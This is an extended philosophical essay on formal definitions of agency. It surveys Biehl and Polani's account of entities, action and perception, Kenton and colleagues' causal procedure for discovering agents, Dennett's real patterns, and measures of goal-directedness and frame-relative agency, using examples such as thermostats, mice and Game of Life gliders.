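The solution is ingenious, but it requires very little for an entity to act. In one history, X and Y are both 0 at every step. In another, X is always 1 and Y is still 0. Because the surroundings are the same in both histories and X has a different value at the next step, X acts at steps 1 and 2 of the first history just by staying at 0. The entity that exists only at steps 1 and 3 never acts, because it never exists for two steps in a row. Biehl describes the definition as deliberately weak and admits that one of the actions in the examples seems to call its motivation into question.

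Another difficulty is that, under the definition, X does not act when its copy Z is present, because Z belongs to the surroundings of X and no two histories have the same Z but a different X. Likewise, a person would not be acting if a perfect brain scanner had already recorded their next movement, though the same movement would be an action if the scanner were off. Biehl and Polani accept the general point, since they note that any observer who once knew the difference between the two entities must have forgotten it by time t. But we often know exactly what a friend is about to do, and that doesn't make it any less the friend's action.

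A Parkinson's tremor would also normally count as an action, because nothing outside the body determines it. Biehl and Polani don't require actions to have a purpose, which they leave to a later definition of goals.

### Perceiving as sorting the surroundings

Biehl and Polani count every effect of the surroundings on an entity as perception. An entity is a complete life history, however, so there is nothing left for the surroundings to change. Their solution is again to compare it with other entities:

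1. Take all entities that are identical to this one up to time t and still exist at the next step.
2. Group them by what they are like at the next step. Each group is a *branch*.
3. For every state of the surroundings that can occur together with at least one of these entities, work out the probability of each branch, given that one of the branches occurs.
4. Put two states of the surroundings together if they give every branch the same probability.

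The resulting groups of surroundings are the entity's perceptions at time t. If there is only one group, the surroundings make no difference and the entity perceives nothing. The method generalises Beer's analysis of the glider to universes that involve chance.

The method works properly only if two entities with the same past never occur in the same history and later differ. Otherwise the branch probabilities may add up to more than 1. Entities based on integration break this condition. For example, "X is 0 at steps 1 and 2" and "X is 0 at steps 1, 2 and 3" are the same at step 1 and occur in the same histories. This overlap is harmless because X is 0 at step 2 in both. There is only one branch, whatever Y is, so X does not perceive Y. In the noisy version, Biehl had to choose which overlapping entities to compare, and two different choices gave slightly different results.

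### The perception-action loop

Most formal work on agents assumes from the start that one variable M describes the agent and another variable E describes its environment. The next value of each depends on the present values of both. This is the *perception-action loop*. If we count the possible histories of M as the entities, Biehl and Polani show, their definition of perception reduces to the usual one. For an agent in state m, two states of the environment e and e′ are the same perception if

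p(M_{t+1} | m, e) = p(M_{t+1} | m, e′)

for every possible next state of M. The overlap problem disappears because M can have only one history at a time.

The thermostat with thresholds at 19 and 21 degrees shows what the definitions imply. Let M be the switch and E the room temperature, both checked once a minute. The table gives the next state of the switch.

| Switch now | Below 19 | 19 to 21 | Above 21 | What the thermostat can distinguish |
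|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | on | off | off | below 19 from everything else |
| On | on | on | off | above 21 from everything else |

The thermostat perceives the difference between 18 and 20 degrees only when the heater is off, which seems sensible. At 20 degrees the switch's next state depends on whether it is on or off now, so the thermostat acts. At 18 degrees the switch will be on next whatever its present state, so the thermostat doesn't act. This result is stranger than the one for perception, because the thermostat acts when it leaves the heater alone but not when it turns the heater on because the room is cold. A thermostat with a single threshold would never act.

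In the loop, action in this sense is equivalent to *non-heteronomy*, a condition that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2008 as part of a measure of autonomy. It means that the environment does not determine what the agent does. They measured it by the conditional entropy H(M_{t+1} | E_t), the average uncertainty about the agent's next state given the environment's present state. Biehl and Polani prove that this entropy is greater than zero exactly when some entity in the loop acts at time t. With n alternative actions, it is at most log₂ n bits. If X is the agent and Y the environment, it is 1 bit, the maximum for two alternatives.

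A coin tossed afresh at each step would also score 1 bit. Bertschinger and colleagues excluded it by also requiring *self-determination*, which means that the agent's present state should help to determine its next one. Biehl excludes it through the choice of entities, since independent tosses have zero integration and so don't form an entity. Neither approach excludes X, because its present value completely determines its next value.

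The loop is also symmetric between agent and environment, so we can swap them. The room's next temperature depends on whether the heater is on, so the room perceives the switch. It also depends on how warm the room is now, so the same switch state can lead to different temperatures, which means the room acts. We therefore can't use action and perception to decide whether the thermostat or the room is the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues wanted a definition that could identify the agent in a model with unlabelled variables, and it now seems that only goals could distinguish the agent from its environment.

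### Goals and other gaps

Biehl hopes that goals will become visible once we can attribute a whole sequence of actions and perceptions to one entity, but doesn't say what to look for in the sequence. Orseau and Ring speculated in 2012 that an agent's task might be to preserve some chosen "heart" pattern for as long as possible. Biehl rejects this because the laws of the universe should determine what agents need to preserve. Otherwise, the best laws for preserving the pattern would be ones under which nothing ever changes.

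Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul come closer to a goal that belongs to the entity itself in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. They show how to use a glider's own organisation to derive the conditions under which it can survive, so nobody has to choose them. These conditions would give the glider a norm of the kind that Barandiaran and colleagues ask for. But the problems of treating survival as a goal would remain, since even a block has conditions for survival.

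*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, an essay from AI safety research, instead defines optimising systems. It uses the game partly because the game has no ready-made division between agent and environment. Under this definition, a glider is not an optimising system, and the essay likens it to a satellite in orbit. The eater, a pattern that can destroy an incoming glider and regain its own shape, does count, like a ball in a valley. Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo have since taken another approach, asking when we can consistently interpret a system as having beliefs and goals.

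Even without goals, the definitions are very hard to apply. In the example with two variables and three steps, there are 203 ways to divide each history. A theorem in the thesis reduces the work, since we can find all the entities by sorting the divisions of whole histories instead of testing every pattern. In the example, only two divisions have an integration of zero, the one that leaves the history whole and the one that separates X from Y. The second is finer and consists of entities, and by the theorem, a similar result holds in general. But a seven-by-seven grid over three steps has 147 values and more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible divisions. Biehl therefore expects proofs to be more useful than simulations. The thesis does not establish whether a glider, its main illustration, has positive integration.

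The choice of entity set also remains open. The definitions of action and perception work with any set, including one based on Beer's closure condition, so we can use them to identify what acts only after we have decided what counts as an entity.

Biehl calls the definitions tentative and suggests how to test a complete version. It should be able to predict, from the chemicals in a beaker and the surrounding conditions, whether something like a bacterium will appear. Alternatively, researchers could use it to predict which computer simulations will contain agents, then run them and see whether they find the results convincing. Both tests rely on our recognising an agent when we see one.

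## Can agents be found from causes and effects alone?

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A mouse that runs to the right because the cheese is usually there fits this definition, since it will learn to run left if somebody keeps putting the cheese on the left. The definition excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would not grow if somebody widened the pipe.

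Put this way, the definition mentions actions, so it breaks the rule that Barandiaran and colleagues set. The formal version mentions only variables, their effects on one another, and the experiments that reveal those effects.

### Variables for how things respond

A *causal graph* has an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. An experimenter can test for an arrow with an *intervention*, which sets a variable's value regardless of its usual causes. For example, pushing a barometer's needle down by hand does not cause a storm, so there is no arrow from the needle to the storm.

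In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. D is the direction in which it sets off, and X is the square where it ends up. Ice on the floor may make the mouse slip the other way, so it ends up where it was heading with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The arrows run from D to X and from X to U.

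Kenton and colleagues then give every variable a *mechanism variable*, which represents how that variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's *decision rule*, the rule it follows on a single run. Researchers who use causal graphs usually assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. For example, the physical law that makes air colder at high altitude is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. This assumption fails for a mouse that learns, because its decision rule depends on p and q.

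The experimenter intervenes on a mechanism by changing it for a whole series of runs. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has learned where it usually is, gives the mouse no chance to adjust. If the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left from then on, the mouse can learn this. The experimenter can then find the mouse's new decision rule by recording many runs after it has finished learning.

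If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), since it succeeds either by going right when the cheese is on the right or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left.

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it sets off right | If it sets off left | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
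| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

A mouse that learns the best direction will therefore change its decision rule when either p or q changes. The graph needs arrows from both of these mechanisms to the mechanism of D.

### From arrows to decisions and goals

The procedure for finding agents has five steps:

1. Find the arrows. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed, vary the first and check whether the second responds.
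2. Take each arrow from the mechanism of some variable W to the mechanism of another variable V. Stop W from affecting anything further, and check that V's mechanism *still* responds to W's.
3. Let W have its effects again, but stop V from affecting anything. Check that V's mechanism *no longer* responds to W's.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, call it *terminal*. Label V a decision and W a utility, which is something the decision is meant to achieve.
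5. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

The arrow from q to the mouse's decision rule passes both checks. Nothing in the model depends on whether the mouse gets the cheese, so step 2 makes no difference. For step 3, the experimenter could put the mouse in a random square regardless of which direction it chooses. The mouse then has no reason to change direction when the cheese moves, so the response disappears. D is therefore a decision and U is its utility.

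The arrow from p fails at step 2, because the mouse stops adjusting to the ice if the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. So the procedure does not label X a utility. This seems right, because reaching a particular square matters to the mouse only as a way to get cheese.

Step 3 is important because some natural processes also respond to what happens downstream. Suppose a stream divides around an island and wears away the bed of the left channel. If the bed is soft, the channel deepens and takes more of the water over the years, so the way the stream divides depends on how easily water erodes the bed. Now suppose a digger deepens the channel at a steady rate, however much water flows there. A faster digger would still draw more water into the channel. The division of the water responds even when the water has no effect on the bed, so the arrow is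 not terminal and the stream has not made a decision.

### What the experiments add

A clockwork mouse that always goes right would leave the same record as the real one while the cheese was usually on the right. After the cheese moved, the real mouse would learn to go left and get it on 70% of runs, while the clockwork mouse would get it on 30%. The procedure doesn't identify the clockwork mouse as an agent because its decision rule doesn't respond to anything.

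This also removes the trivial goals that fit every policy. If we say that the clockwork mouse's goal is to go right, we can add a variable that equals 1 whenever it does. The mouse would still go right if we changed this variable's mechanism so that only going left counted as success. The procedure tests whether a system's behaviour would change if success required something else, and for many systems it would not.

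It handles action in the same way. Someone reaching for a cup would reach differently if the usual movement knocked the cup over, whereas a tremor continues whatever its consequences. This identifies the reach as a decision, and the tremor as not one, without anyone labelling them beforehand. Perception can be identified only after decisions, because Kenton and colleagues interpret an arrow into a decision as information available to the agent. The sun affects both the lizard and the stone, but only the lizard can use the heat as information, because only the lizard makes decisions.

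It is less clear whether the definition goes beyond behaviour. The real mouse learns from its own runs, so its policy over its whole life includes how it would respond to a series of failures. A huge lookup table with an entry for every possible series of runs would also pass the test. For systems like these, the procedure is a well-designed set of experiments on their policies. It tests more than the policy only when something outside the system adapts that policy.

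### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature falls below 19 degrees, the thermostat signals "on", the room gets colder, and the signal stays "on". The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat to signal "off" when the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

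This means that we can't tell from policy alone whether something is an agent. If two thermostats were identical, but a designer made one and an accident in a scrapyard produced the other, only the first would belong to a larger system that adapts. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change the heater before anyone built the thermostat, or at least find out what the designers would have done with a different heater. The result also fits Jonas's view that a torpedo's purpose belongs to somebody else.

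Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A trained program whose policy no longer changes is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

A bacterium may be in the same position as the thermostat. If a chemical that normally accompanies food began to accompany poison, a bacterium that innately swims towards it might keep doing so. Over many generations, selection would favour bacteria that stayed away, so the lineage would adapt although no individual did. Yet Barandiaran and colleagues treat the individual bacterium as a clear case of an agent.

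MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in an essay for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, accept adaptation at several speeds, from a person putting on a coat when cold to a species growing warmer fur. They follow Dennett in distinguishing agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They place language models among those that learn from others, partly because a prompt can teach a model something new, which may let it adapt without further training. Anyone using the definition still has to decide how long to wait for an adaptation and whether to count a species as the thing that adapts.

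### What the procedure takes for granted

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure labels everything correctly under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds to every change in the best possible way for its utility, which real mice don't do. Another is that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. A sceptic would want an argument for this assumption, because it amounts to saying that only decisions can pass the tests. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that without it the procedure may give false positives. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure finds ideal agents, but not that everything it finds is an agent.

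The experimenter must also make each change in a way that the system can detect. If someone's heater secretly became a cooler, they would keep turning it up for a while, and we would say that they hadn't noticed. We would need to know what an unfamiliar organism can sense before concluding anything from its failure to adapt. A successful adaptation is much better evidence, since it shows that the organism somehow detected the change.

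The most important thing the procedure takes as given is the list of variables. Kenton and colleagues say openly that a variable is a decision or a utility only relative to the other variables in the model. They illustrate this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
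| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

The designer would have drawn a different blueprint if people measured temperature on a different scale. If we leave the blueprint out of the model, the thermometer is the first variable to reflect the designer's choice, so it gets the label "decision". The label marks where the designer's influence enters the model and doesn't mean that the thermometer decides anything.

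Other choices of variables leave a model with no agent in it. In the essay by MacDermott and colleagues, Mr Jones runs a sprinkler because it makes his grass green, and would use it less if the grass needed less water. If the sprinkler breaks, a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass has no agent, but one that also includes his walks around the garden may still have one. Mr Jones is the same in both models, so whether an agent is found depends on which variables are included. Abel and colleagues use this kind of dependence to argue that agency is relative to a frame of reference.

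The distinction between mechanisms and ordinary variables causes a similar problem. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the 2022 paper, which two of them helped to write, never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example, a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and runs towards it. If we model the cheese's position, the mouse's direction and whether it gets the cheese as ordinary variables, there are no arrows between mechanisms, so the procedure finds no agent. We could also treat the cheese's position as a mechanism, since it determines which direction leads to success. With mechanism variables, the procedure finds an agent in essentially the same causal model.

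Kenton and colleagues offer a partial answer by describing mechanisms as what stays fixed during a run but can change between runs. The distinction is clear for a laboratory mouse, whose run begins when someone puts it in the box. But a wild mouse's life isn't divided into runs, so an observer has to choose where each run starts and ends.

The choice of variables can also affect the number of agents. Some learning programs have a critic, which predicts the reward for each possible action, and an actor, which follows the critic's advice. The procedure finds two agents in a detailed model of such a program and one in a coarser model. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate. They do consider it an error that the procedure merges a person and a robot into a single agent when the two share the same utility.

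Even with suitable variables, the experiments would be hard to carry out. The proof assumes that the experimenter can make any variable respond to its causes in any way, while holding everything else fixed. This is possible in many computer simulations but hard to imagine for a bacterium in a pond. MacDermott and colleagues call the procedure theoretical and propose a measure of goal-directedness that needs no mechanism variables.

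### Does causation presuppose agents?

The definition explains agents in terms of causes and effects, but some philosophers explain causes in terms of what agents can do. In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that an event A causes an event B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. If both explanations are definitions, they form a larger version of the circle between "agent" and "action".

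Menzies and Price thought they could avoid circularity in their theory. They argued that we learn what "bringing about" means by doing one thing and thereby achieving another, just as we learn what "looks red" means by seeing red things. This may explain how a child acquires the idea of a cause. But a definition of agency that relied on this account would assume that we already recognise agency in our own case, and it would help us little with the bacterium.

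The philosopher James Woodward replies that causation doesn't depend on agents, because an intervention need not be anyone's action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a free action isn't even enough. An experimenter might freely choose to set a barometer's needle to match the air pressure. The needle would go on predicting storms without causing them. Woodward instead requires four things of an intervention. Suppose we want to know whether a drug causes recovery, and a random draw decides who gets it:

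- The draw alone determines who takes the drug.
- The draw affects recovery only through the drug, and not, for example, through a placebo effect.
- Nothing that influences the draw also affects recovery in some other way.
- The draw leaves all other causes of recovery as they were, apart from any through which the drug itself works.

None of these conditions mentions people or choices, so a natural event can meet them. If a flood moved a colony's food to the other side of a field and the mice changed their route, we could learn something about their decisions without any experimenter. Causation doesn't require an observer either, since the moon caused tides before anyone was there to notice them.

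Woodward's conditions use causal words such as "affects", so they can't reduce causation to something else. According to the encyclopedia, this isn't a vicious circle, because we can check the conditions without already knowing whether the drug causes recovery. Gijsbers and de Bruin (2014), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, object that this makes it mysterious how anyone acquires their *first* causal knowledge. They suggest that this knowledge grows out of a more basic notion of agency. Even if they are right, their point concerns how we learn about causes, and it doesn't show that we must define causation by agency.

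Woodward's reply is enough to avoid the circularity. A definition of agency may use causation as a basic notion, provided that causal facts don't themselves depend on agents. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014), Price largely gives up the rival approach of defining causation in terms of agency. He concedes that building causation out of agency would be like making bricks out of a special kind of brick, and he now wants only to explain why creatures like us talk about causes. That explanation requires our ancestors to have been agents, but not to have had the concept of an agent.

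Interventions may require something outside the system. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work on causal graphs Kenton and colleagues build on, wrote that if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". A programmer can switch on a cell in the Game of Life because the programmer is outside the grid, but nobody is outside the real universe. Some philosophers reply that we can suppose the universe's state were different and work out what would follow from the laws, and that this is enough to give causal claims a meaning.

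Price still maintains that what counts as an intervention depends on an agent's point of view. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, we don't say that a stranger in a distant city caused the death by failing to bring some, because we don't regard the stranger's visit as a serious possibility. Woodward accepts that such judgements partly reflect our interests. Price goes further and imagines agents for whom time runs the other way, who would call our effects causes. He compares "cause" with "foreigner", a word that people on each side of a border correctly apply to those on the other. If he is right, we can still use causation in a definition of agency, but observers with different views of what could have been otherwise may find different agents.

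## Is agency in the system or in the observer's description?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system is an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it is a good way to predict what it will do. To take the *intentional stance* towards something, we assume that it has beliefs and goals, work out what it would be rational for it to do given those, and predict that it will do that. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup, and with the design stance, which assumes that the thing works as designed.

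This is a version of the view that behaviour is enough to define agency, because how the system works inside doesn't matter. But the goal has to help predict the behaviour as well as fit it. "It wants to do exactly what it does" fits a rolling rock, but doesn't help anyone predict where the rock will go.

If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that they will duck. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, points out that predicting this from the physical stance would require tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from nerve to nerve, which nobody can do. This suggests that we may describe people as agents only because we can't do the physics, which would make agency a fact about the observer.

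### When is a pattern real?

Dennett replies that the patterns we find from the intentional stance are real, and uses printed dots to explain what this means. A rectangle of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray dots, a message that describes the bars and lists the exceptions is much shorter. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A noisy pattern can still be real. If each dot has a one in four chance of being the wrong colour, the best code for the exceptions takes about 730 bits, so knowing about the bars still saves some bits. If the chance is one in two, knowing about the bars saves nothing, so there is no pattern.

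In the Game of Life, one can build a computer out of gliders and other patterns, and therefore an arrangement of cells that plays chess against itself. Anyone can predict it perfectly by applying the Game of Life's rule to a few trillion cells for a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who recognises the chess player can predict its next move far more quickly, though less reliably, by looking for a good move. An observer who only applied the rule would make no mistakes but would miss this regularity, which exists however well the cells can be predicted.

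Dennett also thinks that two observers can find different patterns in the same data and that both patterns can be real. Suppose Brown and Jones each attribute beliefs and desires to Ella and bet on what she will do. They mostly agree, but sometimes Brown expects her to order the steak and Jones the lobster. Each wins some of these bets, and over the years both do much better than chance. In Dennett's view, there may be no further fact about what Ella really believes, and the choice between the two descriptions is "up to the observer". Donald Davidson had compared such differences to the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Dennett rejects the comparison because converting a temperature from one scale to the other never changes the prediction about whether water will freeze, whereas Brown's and Jones's descriptions sometimes lead to different predictions about Ella.

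Brown and Jones disagree about which beliefs Ella has but agree that she has some, and anyone who refused to attribute any to her would predict her behaviour less accurately than either of them. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that agency is up to the observer. The thermostat is a less clear case, because its switching rule is as short as a description of its supposed goal and predicts its behaviour just as well.

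According to *Really Real Patterns* (2022), it is unclear how far Dennett's account is a form of realism. The paper proposes judging a pattern by how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having it, and counting the pattern as well instantiated if a short program can do the interpreting. A program that interpreted the successive states of a rock as the moves of a chess game would have to list every pairing of state and move, so the rock would not be a chess player in any interesting sense.

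### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. A "device" description directly states how the system responds to its inputs. An "agent" description states a goal and leaves us to work out the responses. Let D be the average probability that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and A the average for the agent descriptions. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

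P(agent) = A / (A + D)

They tested this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and picks a best move with some fixed probability. In the device descriptions, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. Those two factors combine into 24 situations, which allow about 3 × 10¹⁴ exact rules. The table shows −ln D and −ln A, so lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

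| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
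| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

The results mostly match what people would say. The odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle going straight to the balloon is an agent. Because the blue balloon is hard to reach, the detour to it does not count heavily against agency. But the random triangle has a 0.92 probability of being a device only because the calculation allows only two explanations, and both are bad. Giving every move a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, which is better than either.

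Whether the triangle that switches balloons counts as an agent depends on which agents the observer considers. The figure of 30.3 comes from descriptions that allow an agent to change its goal. Without those descriptions, the figure is 92.1 and the triangle counts as a device, although its moves are the same. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the probability subjective. They also assume a system with known inputs and outputs, a map of the grid and a list of four possible goals.

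A more general version would replace these lists with all possible computer programs, giving shorter programs more weight. But a device program can contain a general planner, which works out what an agent with a given goal would do. The device description is then longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner, which limits how much better the agent description can be. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for the time they take to run. However, if this penalty covers every calculation a device makes and none of an agent's planning, everything may look like an agent, so they suggest a handicap for agents to compensate. How clearly agents can be distinguished from devices therefore depends on how heavily computation is penalised, which varies between observers.

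### Better than chance

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does. In their simplest example, the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and a mouse that can see it runs towards it 80% of the time. They model a mouse that wants the cheese, has a certain level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible, and choose the level of competence that best predicts the real mouse. If the mouse has n options, its score is

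average of ln(probability the model gave to what the mouse did) − ln(1/n)

Here the best model also has the mouse run towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50 and chance gives ln ½ ≈ −0.69, so the score is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because that is just as unlikely to be an accident, though a minus sign could be added to mark the difference. A clockwork mouse that always goes right scores zero for the goal of reaching the cheese.

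The measure can be used when the goal is unknown. An algorithm can search a range of goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour, but this may not be the real goal. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policies for reaching target areas of various sizes in a small grid. As the target grew, the score for the true goal fell, since hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the policies always led to the nearest part of the target, which made that part look like the whole goal.

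The modeller has to choose which variable is the decision, what the options are and which variables the goal may concern. If we add a third option, staying put, the score of a mouse that always runs to the cheese rises to ln 3, or about 1.10, although its behaviour hasn't changed. If the goal may concern the system's own outputs, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, so the modeller has to exclude them. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence for a goal, relative to a chosen set of variables. A low score may only mean that we haven't thought of the right goal.

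Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze with a black hole where the cheese would be, and it ends up in the black hole whichever way it runs. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how we formalise the situation. They also ask how to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin, or wanting this piece of cheese from wanting any cheese. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems correct, but fit can be objective. How well a nautical chart fits a coast depends on the chart as well as the coast, but the chart's errors are real and can cause a shipwreck.

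### Beliefs inside the machine

Both measures treat the system as a black box. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look at its internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which one can't see the true state of the world but receives hints about it, and earns rewards that depend on that state and on one's actions. Biehl and Virgo consider a machine whose output depends only on its present internal state. An interpretation gives each internal state a belief, meaning a probability for every possible hidden state of the world, and has to meet two conditions:

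1. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief that goes with the new state is the one Bayes' rule yields from the old belief and the input.
2. The machine's output in each internal state is the best action given the belief that goes with that state.

In their example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. If the number is 0.5, one input raises it to 0.648 and the other lowers it to 0.12, as Bayes' rule requires for this decision problem. The machine switches to its other action when the number falls below about 0.119.

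Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine *together with* such an interpretation. The beliefs must be consistent with one another but need not be true, so the machine's actual surroundings are irrelevant. Unlike Dennett, they don't require the interpretation to improve anyone's predictions.

Looking inside a machine narrows the possible interpretations. A thermostat's switch has two states, so the thermostat can have at most two different beliefs, and we can't interpret it as remembering a week of weather. But more than one interpretation usually remains. Doubling the rewards still makes no difference, and we can add a coin that affects neither the inputs nor the rewards to the hidden world, and say the machine always gives heads a probability of one half.

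Another interpretation fits every deterministic machine. In this interpretation, the hidden state of the world is an exact copy of the machine's internal state, and the reward is 1 for the output the machine actually gives in that state and 0 for any other. The copy changes by the same rule as the original, so the machine's belief about it is always correct and its output is always the best. This gives the machine the trivial goal of doing exactly what it does. Knowing the internal states therefore rules out some accounts of what a machine believes, but it doesn't establish that the machine believes anything.

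### The four commitments

Abel and colleagues divide the account of agency by Barandiaran and colleagues into four properties and argue that each depends on a choice. They call these four choices together a *reference frame* and conclude that there is no agency apart from such a frame.

| Property | What the frame has to supply | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Being an individual | a boundary | Most agents have several plausible boundaries, and moving the boundary can change which policy is best |
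| Being the source of action | a set of causal variables | The same situation can contain an agent under one set of variables and none under another |
| Having a goal | a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones | Every system with outputs fits some goal |
| Being adaptive | a decision about which changes in behaviour count | Every policy is adaptive by one standard and fixed by another |

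The first three arguments draw on results about boundaries, causal models and the ambiguity of goals. The argument about adaptivity goes back to the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that "every system is adaptive with respect to" something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to. For example, a rule that assigns an action to each input is adaptive if any change in output counts, because its output changes with the input. But it can also be seen as a fixed rule that never adapts, because it always gives the same output for the same input. Abel and colleagues cite a theorem from their earlier work that extends this to all policies.

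In the general case, an observer chooses a set of behaviours that count as unchanging, and calls a system adaptive if it moves from one of them to another. If the set contains only "always on" and "always off", the thermostat adapts several times a day. If the set also contains "on below 19, off above 21", the thermostat never adapts, but a mouse that learns where the cheese is does. If the set contains every complete policy, even the mouse doesn't adapt, because its complete policy already includes its learning.

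Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they offer neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. They infer that agency depends on the frame because it combines four properties that each do. A proof would need at least one more step, because a combination of frame-dependent properties can be the same in every frame. For example, whether a tree is on your left depends on where you stand, and so does whether it is on your right, but it is never on both sides at once. To show that a wolf's agency depends on the frame, they need one frame in which the wolf has all four properties and another in which it lacks one. They can easily find both if any frame is allowed, since they can always count the wolf's complete policy as fixed. The argument therefore depends on whether that frame is as good as the others.

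### Necessary choices and arbitrary choices

Abel and colleagues call the four commitments "arbitrary", but most of their arguments show only that we have to choose something. Choosing a boundary can be a way of selecting the system we are asking about. Similarly, a doctor has to choose a patient to ask about before saying whether a dose is dangerous, but doesn't get to decide the answer for that patient.

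The choice of causal variables can be mistaken. If a model leaves out air pressure, a barometer seems to cause storms. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) gives a simple example in which an outside timetable determines what happens next. If we wrongly list the timetable as the system's action, the system appears to have one bit of control over its surroundings when it has none. An experimenter could discover the error by finding that nothing in the system can alter the timetable. The observer still has some choice of variables, because two accurate models can differ in which agents they contain.

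For goals, Abel and colleagues mention usefulness as a possible principle, following Dennett. Usefulness isn't arbitrary either, because a useful description has to predict well enough to win bets, which astrology doesn't. Dennett lets the observer decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler description. That decision can change whether a thermostat counts as an agent, but a description of Ella without beliefs or desires would be useless to anyone with human powers of calculation.

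Adaptivity seems the most arbitrary of the four, because nothing in the thermostat determines whether "on below 19, off above 21" is one behaviour or two. Whichever we choose, the thermostat adapts its output to the temperature but does not adapt its rule to the results. The choice only affects whether we call it adaptive. Zadeh's remark suggests that a definition of agency could avoid this choice by saying what an agent has to adapt, and to what, although it would then need a reason for requiring that kind of adaptation.

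### What would all frames agree on?

A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. This doesn't make speed a matter of opinion. Physics has a rule for converting one speed into the other, and some facts need no conversion. At everyday speeds, observers on the train and on the platform agree about how fast the passenger is approaching the carriage door, and at any speed they agree about whether the passenger walks into it.

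Adlam (2025) argues in *Wigner's Frame* that symmetries can be used to separate properties that have meaning only relative to an external reference system from those that don't need one. Applied to quantum mechanics, Adlam argues, this means there can be an absolute fact about what an observer saw relative to their own frame, even if there is no fact about how two observers' frames are related. So a property can be relative to a frame without being subjective. But physicists can say exactly which changes of frame are allowed, and nobody has done this for agency.

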